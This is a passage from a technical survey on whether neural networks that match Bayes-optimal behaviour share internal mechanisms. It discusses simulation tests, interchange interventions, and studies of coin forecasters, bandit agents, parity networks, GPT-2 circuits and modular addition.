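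A researcher can recover a model from a coin forecaster too. In a run of heads from the first toss, the optimal forecasts are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Their running products, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, are the probabilities of one, two and three heads in a row. These equal the averages of θ, θ² and θ³ over the supply of coins, where θ is a coin's probability of heads. With more forecasts, the researcher can reconstruct the uniform prior more accurately. The same calculation gives the same prior for the error-corrector, even though it never represents a prior.

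## Comparing internal structure by simulation between state machines

Every exactly optimal recurrent forecaster for the coin carries the counts of tosses in its state, so finding the counts there doesn't distinguish one such forecaster from another. A researcher can learn more by comparing two agents as whole state machines, checking whether their states correspond and continue to correspond as new tosses come in. Mikulik and colleagues did this by testing for simulation, a relation they adapted from computer science.

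### Simulation on the coin

A state machine M simulates a state machine N if some function φ gives every state of N a counterpart among the states of M and meets a condition on transitions and a condition on outputs:

- If an input takes N from state *s* to state *s′*, the same input takes M from φ(*s*) to φ(*s′*).
- For every state *s* and every input, N in state *s* and M in state φ(*s*) give the same output.

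If the two machines start in corresponding states and receive the same inputs, they stay in corresponding states and produce the same outputs. Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent when each simulates the other.

A *list-keeper* stores all the tosses in order and computes its forecast from them, while the counter stores only (*n*, *h*). Let φ map each list to its counts, so that heads-tails-heads becomes (3, 2). If the next toss is heads, the list becomes heads-tails-heads-heads and the counter moves to (4, 3), which matches the counts of the new list. Both machines forecast 3/5 before this toss and 2/3 after it. The same check succeeds for every list, so the counter simulates the list-keeper.

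The list-keeper does not simulate the counter, because heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to one state in the counter and two in the list-keeper. A function from counts to lists would have to send (3, 2) to both lists, which no function can do. The outputs do not rule out a simulation, since both lists lead to a forecast of 3/5.

This holds generally. A machine *merges* two histories if it ends in the same state after both. Ignoring states that no history reaches, M simulates N exactly when their outputs agree after every history and M merges every pair of histories that N merges. If N merged a pair that M kept apart, φ would have to send one state of N to two states of M. If there is no such pair, φ can send N's state after any history to M's state after the same history, and both conditions hold. Two machines therefore simulate each other when their outputs agree and they merge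 exactly the same histories. Their diagrams of states and arrows are then identical except for the labels on the states.

### One direction comes free

The refinement proof shows that an exactly optimal coin forecaster never merges histories with different counts, except perhaps before the last forecast of an episode. The counter therefore merges any histories that such a forecaster merges, and the two make the same forecasts because both are optimal. So the counter simulates every exactly optimal recurrent forecaster, including the list-keeper, the error-corrector and optimal networks that nobody has inspected. Confirming this for a particular network shows only that its forecasts are optimal.

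To simulate the counter, the network must merge all histories with equal counts. For example, all 92,378 orderings of nine heads and ten tails must lead to the same state. Optimal forecasts don't require this merging, and the log loss doesn't reward it. Evidence about the network's structure therefore has to come from testing whether the network simulates the counter.

If a network is only nearly optimal, the counter may simulate it only approximately, because the network may merge a few histories with similar futures. In bandits, an optimal player doesn't always need all four counts, because different records can call for the same actions from then on. If we found all four in a network's state, we would learn somewhat more than its play implies.

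### The test on trained networks

Mikulik and colleagues used ten prediction tasks and four bandits, each lasting 20 steps. Three of the prediction tasks use the coin with different priors, and three have outcomes that fall into three categories. The other four involve continuous quantities with exponential or normal distributions. Two of the bandits give a reward of 1 or 0, and two give rewards drawn from normal distributions. Every task has a known optimal solution, and the optimal agent needs only a few numbers as its state.

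Each network had a layer of LSTM cells between its input and output layers. This layer had 32 cells for prediction tasks and 256 for bandit tasks. The state contained two numbers per cell, so it had 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained the networks ten times on each task, starting from different random weights each time.

Checking every state is impossible when states are lists of real numbers, and two such lists almost never match exactly. Mikulik and colleagues therefore tested for *approximate simulation*.

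1. They ran the network and the optimal agent on the same inputs for 500 episodes and recorded both states at every step. In the bandits, the trained network chose the levers, and the optimal agent received the resulting record.
2. They reduced the network's state to as many numbers as the optimal agent's state has, two for the coin and four for the simplest bandit. They did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They then rescaled the numbers so that each had a variance of 1.
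3. They trained a small feedforward network to act as φ, predicting one agent's state from the other's. They did this once in each direction.
4. On 500 new episodes, they measured two errors. The *state dissimilarity* is the mean squared error between the mapped state and the state that the other agent actually reached. The *output dissimilarity* compares an agent's own outputs with those that the other agent's output rule gives for the mapped state.

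A map that ignored its input would have a state dissimilarity of about 1. Since both agents receive the same inputs, a low value throughout an episode means the mapped states also roughly follow the other agent's transitions.

The table gives median results over the ten training runs for the coin with a uniform prior and the bandit with uniform priors. "Network-to-optimal" means the map takes the network's states to the optimal agent's, which is the free direction.

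| Measure | Coin, untrained | Coin, trained | Bandit, untrained | Bandit, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in behaviour | 3.178 | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Network-to-optimal, states | 0.343 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| Network-to-optimal, outputs | 0.162 | 0.0006 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| Optimal-to-network, states | 0.209 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| Optimal-to-network, outputs | 0.152 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.104 |

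The coin's distance in behaviour is in nats per episode, while the output dissimilarities and the bandit's distance in behaviour appear to be averages per step. The untrained coin network's output dissimilarity of 0.162 adds up to 3.2 nats over 20 forecasts, about the same as its distance in behaviour. A bandit player who falls short by 0.109 per pull loses about 2.2 payoffs in an episode, roughly as much as random play loses.

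### What the trained networks share with the optimal agents

The trained networks' behaviour is very close to Bayes-optimal. The coin network is 0.006 nats per episode from the optimal forecaster, whereas a forecaster that always answers 1/2 would be about 2.7 nats away. The networks' median distances from optimal range from 0.001 to 0.066 nats across all ten prediction tasks, and from 0.002 to 0.010 payoffs per pull in the bandits.

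Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks during training. The ten runs behaved rather differently at first and then converged on the optimal behaviour. The networks learned some parts of an episode before others. Mikulik and colleagues take the convergence as confirmation that the Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point, a policy that further training doesn't change. The decomposition of the log loss predicts this convergence when training succeeds. To see what happens when networks can't reach the optimal policy, they also trained networks that received only a window of recent observations. Short windows damaged performance badly, though in some tasks a window as long as the episode restored almost all of it.

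The network-to-optimal maps work well, as expected for networks that behave like this. An output dissimilarity of 0.0006 nats is about the extra loss from forecasting a probability of 0.52 when 0.5 is optimal.

In the optimal-to-network direction, the coin's output dissimilarity is 0.030 nats, nearly fifty times that in the opposite direction. This is about the extra log loss from forecasting 0.62 when the correct probability is 1/2. The same imbalance appears in all eight prediction tasks with coins, categories or normal distributions, by factors of about 10 to 680. Mikulik and colleagues report numerical problems in estimating divergences for the exponential tasks. The mismatch is worse for the bandits. With uniform priors, the payoff per pull of a trained network acting on mapped optimal states differs from the optimal player's by 0.104, almost as much as that of an untrained network running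 on its own. Two of the other three bandits give similar results.

Mikulik and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the networks' statistics are sufficient but not minimal, so a network's state still depends on the order of the tosses.

But for the coin, the state dissimilarity in the same direction fell from 0.209 to 0.015 during training. The counts therefore predict almost all of the variation in the network's two main directions, and the order of the tosses matters very little there. These two directions contain 94 per cent of the variance of the network's state. This is probably the best evidence in the study that training produced something like the counter, because optimal forecasts alone don't imply it.

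The two results may fit together because of how the output test fills in the network's state. The map supplies only two of the state's 64 principal components, and Mikulik and colleagues set the other 62 to their averages. Those 62 may store the order of the tosses, as the explanation from non-minimal statistics suggests, or they may depend on the counts alone. States determined by two counts can lie on a curved surface in the 64-dimensional space, and two linear components can't fully describe such a surface. A network that merged exactly the right histories would then still forecast badly in this test, because the averages erase information that its output rule uses. Fitting a map from the counts to all 64 components would help separate the two explanations.

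### Networks that match before training

The untrained networks are a useful control. In the bandit with uniform priors, the network-to-optimal state dissimilarity was already 0.036 before training and fell only to 0.023. In the bandit where one lever tends to pay more than the other, it rose from 0.028 to 0.040, so the trained network's states matched the optimal agent's slightly less well than the untrained network's did.

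This reservoir effect occurs because an untrained network rarely merges two histories into the same state. Its states therefore still distinguish most histories, and a flexible map can learn to compute the counts from them. A network that merges no histories satisfies the transition condition for the free direction whatever its outputs are, and fails only the output condition. In the bandit with uniform priors, the network's output dissimilarity was 0.114 before training and 0.002 after.

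For the coin, training did reduce the network-to-optimal state dissimilarity a lot, from 0.343 to 0.031. Perhaps two components of an untrained state are too few for the map to recover the whole record. A low value means little without an untrained network's value for comparison, and there is no agreed threshold below which two agents count as equivalent.

### Agents that earn the same with different states

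Mikulik and colleagues tested only networks trained on log loss or reward. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used simulation to test whether a different training signal brings an agent's states closer to the optimal ones.

The two kinds of agent being compared have nearly the same architecture. Each has a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a narrow *bottleneck* layer of 4 to 16 numbers, and chooses its actions from the bottleneck alone. In the reward-only agent, reward trains every layer. In the predictive agent, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and reward trains only the part that chooses actions from the bottleneck's output. The predictive agent's bottleneck describes a probability distribution, and training penalizes moving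 that distribution far from its previous value.

Optimal actions can require less memory than optimal predictions, so an agent that learns to predict should be more likely to keep a full belief state than one that learns to act.

Both the reward-only and the predictive agents came close to the optimal return in most tasks, including the two-armed bandit, now with 40 pulls. In that task, the optimal-to-network state dissimilarity at the bottleneck was 0.054 for the reward-only agents and 0.008 for the predictive ones. In a game with a moving tiger, the values were 0.063 and 0.018. Agents with almost the same return can therefore differ clearly in how closely their states follow the optimal belief.

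The result depends on the layer, though. In the two-armed bandit, the same measure on the recurrent layer gave 0.114 for the reward-only agents and 0.214 for the predictive ones, which reverses the order. Under the definition of simulation, the recurrent layer is the agent's state, because each update starts from it. The network recomputes the bottleneck from that layer at every step. The predictive agents therefore act on something close to a belief state, but their memory holds much more than that. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the recurrent layers of both kinds of agent deviate from minimal belief states.

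They also tried to find out which part of the training produced the closer match. Without the penalty, the bottleneck usually matched the belief state less well, though it matched better in one of the changing bandits. Letting reward help train the recurrent layer brought no consistent improvement. They attribute the closer match mainly to prediction.

### Whether the difference in states matters

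A NeurIPS reviewer of the study by Mikulik and colleagues found the failure of simulation in the optimal-to-network direction more interesting than the paper suggested. The reviewer thought it might mean that the networks had learned accidental regularities in the training data, which could make them behave differently on unfamiliar tasks. Kuo and colleagues tested behaviour on unfamiliar tasks.

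The experiments used the Tiger game, in which an agent faces two doors. Opening the door with the tiger behind it gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a hint about the tiger's position that is correct with a fixed probability. In the dynamic version, the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step.

Suppose the hints are right 70 per cent of the time and the agent hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to 0.7, drops to 0.66 because the tiger may have moved, and rises to about 0.82 if the next hint agrees. If hints are right 80 per cent of the time, the same two hints raise the belief to about 0.92. Opening the right-hand door has a positive expected reward only if the belief exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91.

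Kuo and colleagues trained both kinds of agent with 70 per cent hints and then tested them with 80 per cent hints, without further training. The predictive agents averaged a return of −15.94, which Kuo and colleagues call near-optimal, and the reward-only agents averaged −25.56. In a second test, the researchers trained agents on tasks with one set of levers and then moved them to tasks with a different set. The predictive agents learned the new tasks faster.

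These results fit the idea that belief-like states generalise better, but they don't establish it. The two kinds of agent differed in training as well as in their states, and the training could have helped in other ways. The Tiger scores are also hard to interpret. If the returns are discounted by 0.95 per step, as the task descriptions suggest, an agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would score about −16 to −17. The better score could therefore come mostly from avoiding the tiger.

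In another task, the *oracle bandit*, only the predictive agents learned the optimal policy. The task has eleven levers and lasts six pulls. One of the first ten levers, the winner, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh lever, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winner's number, so a reward of 0.3 means lever 3 is the winner. An agent that pulls the oracle first and then the winner five times earns about 25.6 on average. An agent that ignores the oracle and tries new levers until it finds the winner averages 14.4. But on the first pull, the oracle gives an average reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random lever among the first ten.

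The reward-only agents learned to start with the oracle but didn't use its answer consistently. Their bottlenecks were far from the optimal beliefs, with an optimal-to-network state dissimilarity of 0.51, compared with 0.023 for the predictive agents. Kuo and colleagues suggest that poor representations limited the reward-only agents' performance. Since the two kinds of agent also behave differently, the comparison can't show which failure caused the other. The tasks where both kinds earn near-optimal returns are better evidence that structure can vary while behaviour stays the same.

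### Maps that are too flexible

Another reviewer of the work by Mikulik and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the structural result was due to the map. The map for the coin has three hidden layers of 64 units and about 8,600 adjustable weights, while the counter has 210 states. The reviewer wanted the test run on an agent that remembers only the last few observations, which should fail it. The published paper reports such agents' performance but not their scores on the structural measures.

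*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves how serious this problem can become for a related method, *causal abstraction*. In causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network's state. Researchers usually test this with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the state that supposedly holds the variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Because a variable may be spread over many units, they first use an invertible *alignment map* to rewrite the state in new coordinates.

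Researchers usually restrict the alignment map to linear functions, although the definition of causal abstraction allows any function. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can map any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states, the property that produces the reservoir effect.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues are consistent with this. Using flexible maps, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on interchange interventions in language models with random weights, on a task of working out which person a sentence refers to. They also aligned the algorithm for this task with small trained models that can't do it. Simpler maps were enough as training went on, so the complexity required may still carry information about a network. But they know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity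 against its accuracy.

This problem clearly affects the network-to-optimal direction of simulation, because a flexible map can calculate the counts from any state that preserves the history. The optimal-to-network direction is safer, because even a flexible map can't send one pair of counts to two different states. If a network stores the order of the tosses in a way that noticeably changes its state, no map from the counts can reproduce that difference.

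One remedy is to allow only linear maps. According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained encode approximate Bayesian beliefs linearly in their final layer, but did so less strongly at some points midway through training. A linear test can therefore fail, which makes passing it more informative. However, the result depends on how the researcher writes the optimal state. The forecast (h+1)/(n+2) is not a linear function of *n* and *h*, so a network that stores the forecast and the number of tosses might map linearly to the error-corrector's state but not to the counter's.

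Another remedy is to test for minimality directly. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, examined networks trained to estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy cues. Other researchers had earlier frozen part of such a network and attached it to a larger one that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which suggested that the frozen part represented a posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a part that copied its inputs would have worked equally well. They call this mistake the *readout fallacy*. A good decoder can compute the posterior from the raw inputs, so its success doesn't show that the network computed it.

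They therefore trained decoders to recover the inputs as well as the posterior. If the inputs are still recoverable, the network hasn't compressed them into a belief. By this standard, neither the networks that combined cues nor recurrent networks that tracked a changing quantity developed minimal codes of the posterior, despite training for near-optimal performance. This agrees with Mikulik and colleagues' explanation of why their optimal-to-network maps failed.

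But minimality may be too strict a standard. A coin network with an extra unit that only stores the first toss can't simulate the counter, even if the rest of it copies the counter perfectly. Kalburge and Lengyel cover such cases with a weaker category, in which a linear readout can recover the posterior and the other information doesn't affect that readout. A failure in the optimal-to-network direction therefore shows that the network keeps extra information, but not that it forecasts by a different method.

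### Histories, optimal solutions and procedures

Sampling limits the comparison in both directions. With coins from the uniform supply, about 25 of the 500 test episodes will have nine heads after 19 tosses, so they cover at most about 25 of the 92,378 possible orderings. A network could map those 25 to nearly the same state and treat many of the others differently. In the bandit tasks, which records occur also depends on which agent plays. A third reviewer asked what would happen if the optimal agent generated the inputs instead of the network. Kuo and colleagues generated them this way, which tests the agents on the records that optimal play produces. Neither choice covers the records that both agents avoid. Mikulik and colleagues expect this incomplete coverage to be the main difficulty in applying the method to more complex agents.

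The comparison also needs an optimal agent whose states researchers can calculate. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with simple formulas for this reason, and in most of the tasks that Kuo and colleagues added, the optimal agent's beliefs consist of only one or two numbers. In richer settings, researchers usually can't compute the optimal solution. They could still use simulation there to compare two trained networks, because it doesn't require optimality. They would learn whether the networks are alike, but not whether either resembles an ideal reasoner.

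Two machines can simulate each other perfectly and still update their states by different steps. Between tosses, the counter's state determines the error-corrector's and vice versa, so the two machines are computationally equivalent in Mikulik and colleagues' sense. But when another head follows heads-tails-heads, the counter adds 1 to each of its numbers, while the error-corrector subtracts its forecast of 3/5 from 1, divides the difference by 6 and adds the result to 3/5. Simulation doesn't reveal this difference because it compares the machines' states only between tosses.

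## What is found inside networks that behave alike

Researchers can't distinguish the counter from the error-corrector by simulation, but they can by changing one part of a network's state and looking at the next forecast.

Suppose one copy of a coin network has processed heads-tails-heads and another a single heads. If the network is a counter, the first copy holds *n* = 3 and *h* = 2, and the second holds *n* = 1 and *h* = 1. If it is an error-corrector, the first copy holds *n* = 3 and *p* = 3/5, and the second holds *n* = 1 and *p* = 2/3. The researcher replaces the first copy's *h* or *p* with the second copy's and leaves *n* unchanged. A counter would then have one head in three tosses and forecast 2/5, whereas an error-corrector would forecast 2/3.

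This is the interchange intervention from the tests of causal abstraction, also known as activation patching. The run that receives the new value is the *base*, and the run that supplies it is the *donor*. A simpler intervention, *ablation*, removes a component or switches it off. If the outputs get worse, the network depends on that component, but this may not reveal much about the algorithm. Removing *n*, for example, would break both a counter and an error-corrector. An interchange is a stricter test because each proposed algorithm implies a particular new output.

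### Thirty networks that compute parity

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used interchange interventions to compare networks that perform equally well. They trained thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a string of binary digits has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. All thirty were right on all 64 possible six-digit strings.

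The researchers then looked for the units that carry the running parity. In each test, the network read a three-digit base string and, separately, a three-digit donor string. The researchers copied the donor's values for some of the units into the base run, then continued that run with three more digits. For example, the base 110 is even, the donor 100 is odd, and the next digits 011 are even. If the copied units carry the parity, the network should now answer "odd", although 110011 is even. The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of strings. The *circuit size* is the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

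Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen of three, and one of four. In half of the combinations the base and donor have the same parity, so copying nothing would succeed about half the time. A score above 90 per cent therefore requires more than 80 per cent success in the other half.

Networks with different circuit sizes may still follow the same procedure of storing the parity and flipping it at every 1. One network could store the parity in two units while another spreads it over three. This would be a difference at Marr's implementational level, and the experiment gives no direct evidence of a difference in the algorithm. The sizes also depend on the threshold. In one network, the best set of three units rose past the 90 per cent threshold during training, so the circuit size fell from four to three while the network's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

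He and colleagues found a similar pattern in six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and all six chose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time. The donor sentence repeats Mary instead of John, so copying the activations of the right heads from it should change the answer from Mary to John.

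Five of these models differ only in their random training seed. In each, exactly one pair of heads passed the 90 per cent threshold. At 95 per cent, three of the five models still needed two heads and the other two needed three. But the best pairs in those two models succeeded about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 to 98 per cent in the other three, so the difference in the number of heads reflects a fairly small difference in performance. The pairs are also in similar positions, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads at the 90 per cent threshold, but it was also trained differently.

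Such comparisons need a lot of data because researchers pick the best of many candidate sets, and some sets will do well by luck. When He and colleagues imitated the usual practice of measuring success on 100 sentences, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time. With 2,000 sentences, they still did so 16 per cent of the time.

The paper is a recent preprint. Its tasks do not involve Bayesian inference. The parity of a string is certain once the digits are known, so a network has no uncertainty to represent. The experiments bear on the general question of whether equal performance implies equal mechanisms.

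### Why more trials may not help

He and colleagues also prove that some claims about mechanism gain no support from any number of behavioural trials. Suppose a claim is true of network A and false of network B, but the two networks produce behavioural data with exactly the same probabilities. Any test of the claim based on those data must then give a positive result equally often for both. If the test is limited to false positives at most 5 per cent of the time, it can correctly give a positive result for A at most 5 per cent of the time, however many trials are run.

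If the data do differ, the number of trials depends on how much they differ. Let *D* be the KL divergence per trial between the network's data and the data from the closest network for which the claim is false, when the researcher chooses the most informative mix of experiments. A test with error rate α that is sure to endorse the true claim eventually needs at least

ln(1/α) ÷ *D*

trials on average. With α = 0.05 and *D* = 0.01 nats, that is about 300 trials. When *D* is zero, no number is enough.

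One example compares two systems with very different wiring. The first is a recurrent network of four units. Each unit reads the other three and computes, with some errors, whether an odd number of them are on. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the previous one, also with errors. The experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads an output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the starting value of every other unit affects the output twice and cancels out, so the input is the only starting value that matters. In both systems, the output equals the input with probability 0.578.

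No amount of data from this experiment can support the claim that the first system is recurrent, or a claim about its *integrated information*. This quantity, which comes from a theory of consciousness, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Also recording a single internal unit would give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right system after about 17 trials.

The proof applies only to the measurements it specifies. Reading the corresponding outputs after one step or three steps would distinguish these two systems without recording their internal activity. Changing when the outputs are read would not distinguish the counter from the error-corrector, because their forecasts always agree.

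### Eliminating hypotheses in a transformer

Other researchers have looked inside networks trained on tasks with an exact Bayesian solution. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used several such tasks and based their account of the mechanism on two of them.

In the *bijection* task, each sequence uses a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. After 15 pairs, the optimal forecast gives each of the five unseen outputs a probability of 1/5. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, so the network can't succeed by memorising them. The entropy of a 2.67-million-parameter transformer's forecasts was, on average, within 0.003 bits of the optimal value.

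The other task uses hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. Every sequence starts with the probabilities for a new model. An ideal forecaster keeps a belief over the five possible states and revises it after each symbol. The transformer was trained on sequences of 20 symbols. Its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.0288 bits at 50.

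Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of this error as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive procedure that works at any position. The error at 50 symbols is still small, but almost 400 times the error at 20. An exact recursive procedure wouldn't become less accurate with length, so at best the network learned an approximate one.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. When the researchers compared different architectures, a transformer of nearly the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, about 650 times the error in the main result. They explain that they had optimised the transformer in the main result for the task. They also report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and a standard inequality limits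 it to about 0.007 for a KL divergence that small. At least one of the two averages must be wrong unless they cover different data.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mechanism in three stages. The first layer assigns the hypotheses to nearly perpendicular directions. The middle layers concentrate attention on the hypotheses that fit the evidence. In the last layers, the network's internal values lie along a curve that follows the remaining uncertainty.

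Removing components gives causal evidence of which ones the networks depend on. In the bijection task, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. A hidden-state transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 50 symbols, so attention in those layers matters for long sequences.

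These results fit the proposed stages, but they would also fit many other procedures that use all the layers. A network could solve the bijection task without searching through the remaining hypotheses, by giving every output the same score and then lowering the score of each output that has appeared. To test the proposed account more directly, a researcher could copy the supposed set of remaining hypotheses from one sequence into another and check whether the forecasts change to match. Agarwal and colleagues report no such experiment. Their other evidence comes from the geometry of the activations and from probes.

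They also trained Mamba, a recurrent type of network without attention, on the hidden-state task. Its error was 0.024 bits, lower than the transformer's 0.049 bits in the same comparison. They conclude that Mamba reaches similar accuracy by a qualitatively different mechanism. The mechanisms must differ somewhat, because Mamba can't use attention to select hypotheses. It is less clear how much the two networks differ at the algorithmic level, because both could update a belief over the hidden states in the same way using different operations.

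### Accumulating evidence about a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke provide stronger causal evidence from their 45 small transformers, which had to infer a parent symbol's value from one or two child symbols. To find where the inference happens, they copied the output of each attention layer between runs. In every network, only one of the two attention layers carried the relevant information, the first in 31 networks and the second in 14.

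The network represents each symbol as a vector, with one part for its role in the group and another for its positive or negative value. When two children have appeared, attention roughly averages their vectors. If one child is positive and the other negative, the value parts cancel, and the network correctly assigns equal probability to the parent's two values.

If both children are positive, the averaged value part is the same as after one positive child, so on its own it would not make the network more confident about the parent. But the parts for the two roles partly cancel, which shortens the whole vector. The final normalisation step then rescales the vector to a standard size, which enlarges the value part and makes the network more confident.

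Under Bayes' rule, a second positive child should double the log-odds of a positive parent. For the predictions that Mohammadpour and Franke withheld from training, the vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the other cases, and the log-odds fell short of the correct value. The same mechanism therefore explains both the generalisation to the withheld cases and the errors on them.

The researchers then changed the value part directly and compared the network's forecasts for the parent and for the child that had not yet appeared. Under Bayes' rule, the two forecasts must change together. For example, if each child matches its parent with probability 0.8 and the parent is positive with probability 0.8, the unseen child should be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The networks' forecasts followed this relation closely over a range of edits. An ablation can't provide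 this kind of evidence, because it comes with no prediction about how two different outputs should change.

Mohammadpour and Franke call the mechanism an implementation of genuine Bayesian inference for the task. It matches Bayes' rule for up to two children, though it averages and rescales instead of multiplying odds. With three positive children, Bayes' rule would triple the log-odds, and there is no obvious reason why the rescaling would do the same.

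### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known earlier case of different algorithms for one task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small transformers can learn at least two algorithms for this task. Both algorithms start by placing each number at its angle on a circle.

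The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

and the resulting angle gives the answer.

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 both make 2, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 11 and 5, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network can get around this by using several circles with different spacings.

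Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and that some networks used more than one algorithm in parallel. In a later paper, He and colleagues cite this work for the observation that networks trained alike can use different algorithms.

The clock and pizza networks give the same answers but score them slightly differently. In the pizza algorithm, but not the clock algorithm, the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two input numbers are. A researcher who recorded the scores as well as the answers would therefore have some behavioural evidence about which algorithm a network uses. Networks that match a Bayesian forecaster's probabilities exactly have identical outputs, so comparing those outputs provides no such evidence.

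McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that these seemingly separate algorithms are all versions of a single, more abstract procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Both descriptions can be right, just as the counter and the error-corrector count as one algorithm or two depending on whether the comparison includes the arithmetic between states.

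### Several explanations of one network

Each network discussed so far has had one proposed explanation, but a network may fit several. If it does, finding that two networks match the same algorithm is weaker evidence that they work alike. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), in which Méloux and colleagues showed that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This holds whether researchers start with a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

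Suppose, for example, that a network predicting coin flips stores the number of flips, *n*, and the forecast, *p*, in separate units, so that it is an error-corrector. A researcher who believes it is a counter can still calculate the number of heads, *h*, from these two numbers. To test this belief after heads-tails-heads, the researcher sets *h* to 1 and keeps *n* at 3, which in this network means setting *p* to 2/5. The network then forecasts 2/5, as a counter would, and passes the test.

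The interchange at the start of this section gave a different result because it replaced the contents of one unit, not a quantity calculated from two. Which explanation passes the test therefore depends on what the researcher allows as a variable. Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem arises generally when alignment maps are unrestricted. Limiting the test to single units excludes the counter here, but it could also exclude a correct explanation in a network that spreads each variable over many units.

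Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to choose one. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0 if each is always closer to its own variant.

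The calibration used networks whose algorithms were known. Six programs for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, four that sort the list and two that count, were each turned into 100 different transformers. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same program had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

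Sun and Toneva then applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on the same name-completion task that He and colleagues used. The average score was 0.13 for pairs of models from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within each family. This agrees with earlier studies of the models' circuits, though some pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain.

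The method still depends on some knowledge of the mechanism. To make the variants for the language models, the researchers needed to know which components were outside the circuit, which they learned from the earlier studies. If several circuits fit a model, the choice among them could affect the score.

Sun and Toneva also note an earlier finding that larger Pythia models use more components for this task even though the interpretation stays the same, so circuit size is a poor guide to the algorithm. He and colleagues found that, to recall capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while related models with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three. This difference is likewise weak evidence that the models use different algorithms.

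### How often the mechanisms matched

Among networks with the same architecture and training, mechanisms have mostly matched at a coarse level and differed in detail. Each of the 45 common-cause transformers used a single attention layer to combine the evidence, but not always the same one. All 30 parity networks carried the parity in four units or fewer, but two picked at random have only about a 50 per cent chance of having the same circuit size. The five GPT-2 models that differ only in their seed all had the same circuit size at one threshold, but only four of the ten pairs matched at the stricter threshold.

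Larger internal differences have mostly appeared between networks that also differ in architecture or training, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, or Mamba and the transformer. The main exception is modular addition, where starting weights alone could affect which algorithm a network learned, at least if the clock and pizza algorithms count as different.

These cases don't show how often, in general, networks that behave alike share a mechanism. Researchers chose the tasks partly because they were easy to analyse, and different studies measured similarity in different ways. Only two of the studies involved exact Bayesian posteriors. One found the same mechanism in all its networks, and the other did not test its proposed mechanism closely enough to tell how similar its networks were.

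## Telling mechanisms apart by changing the conditions

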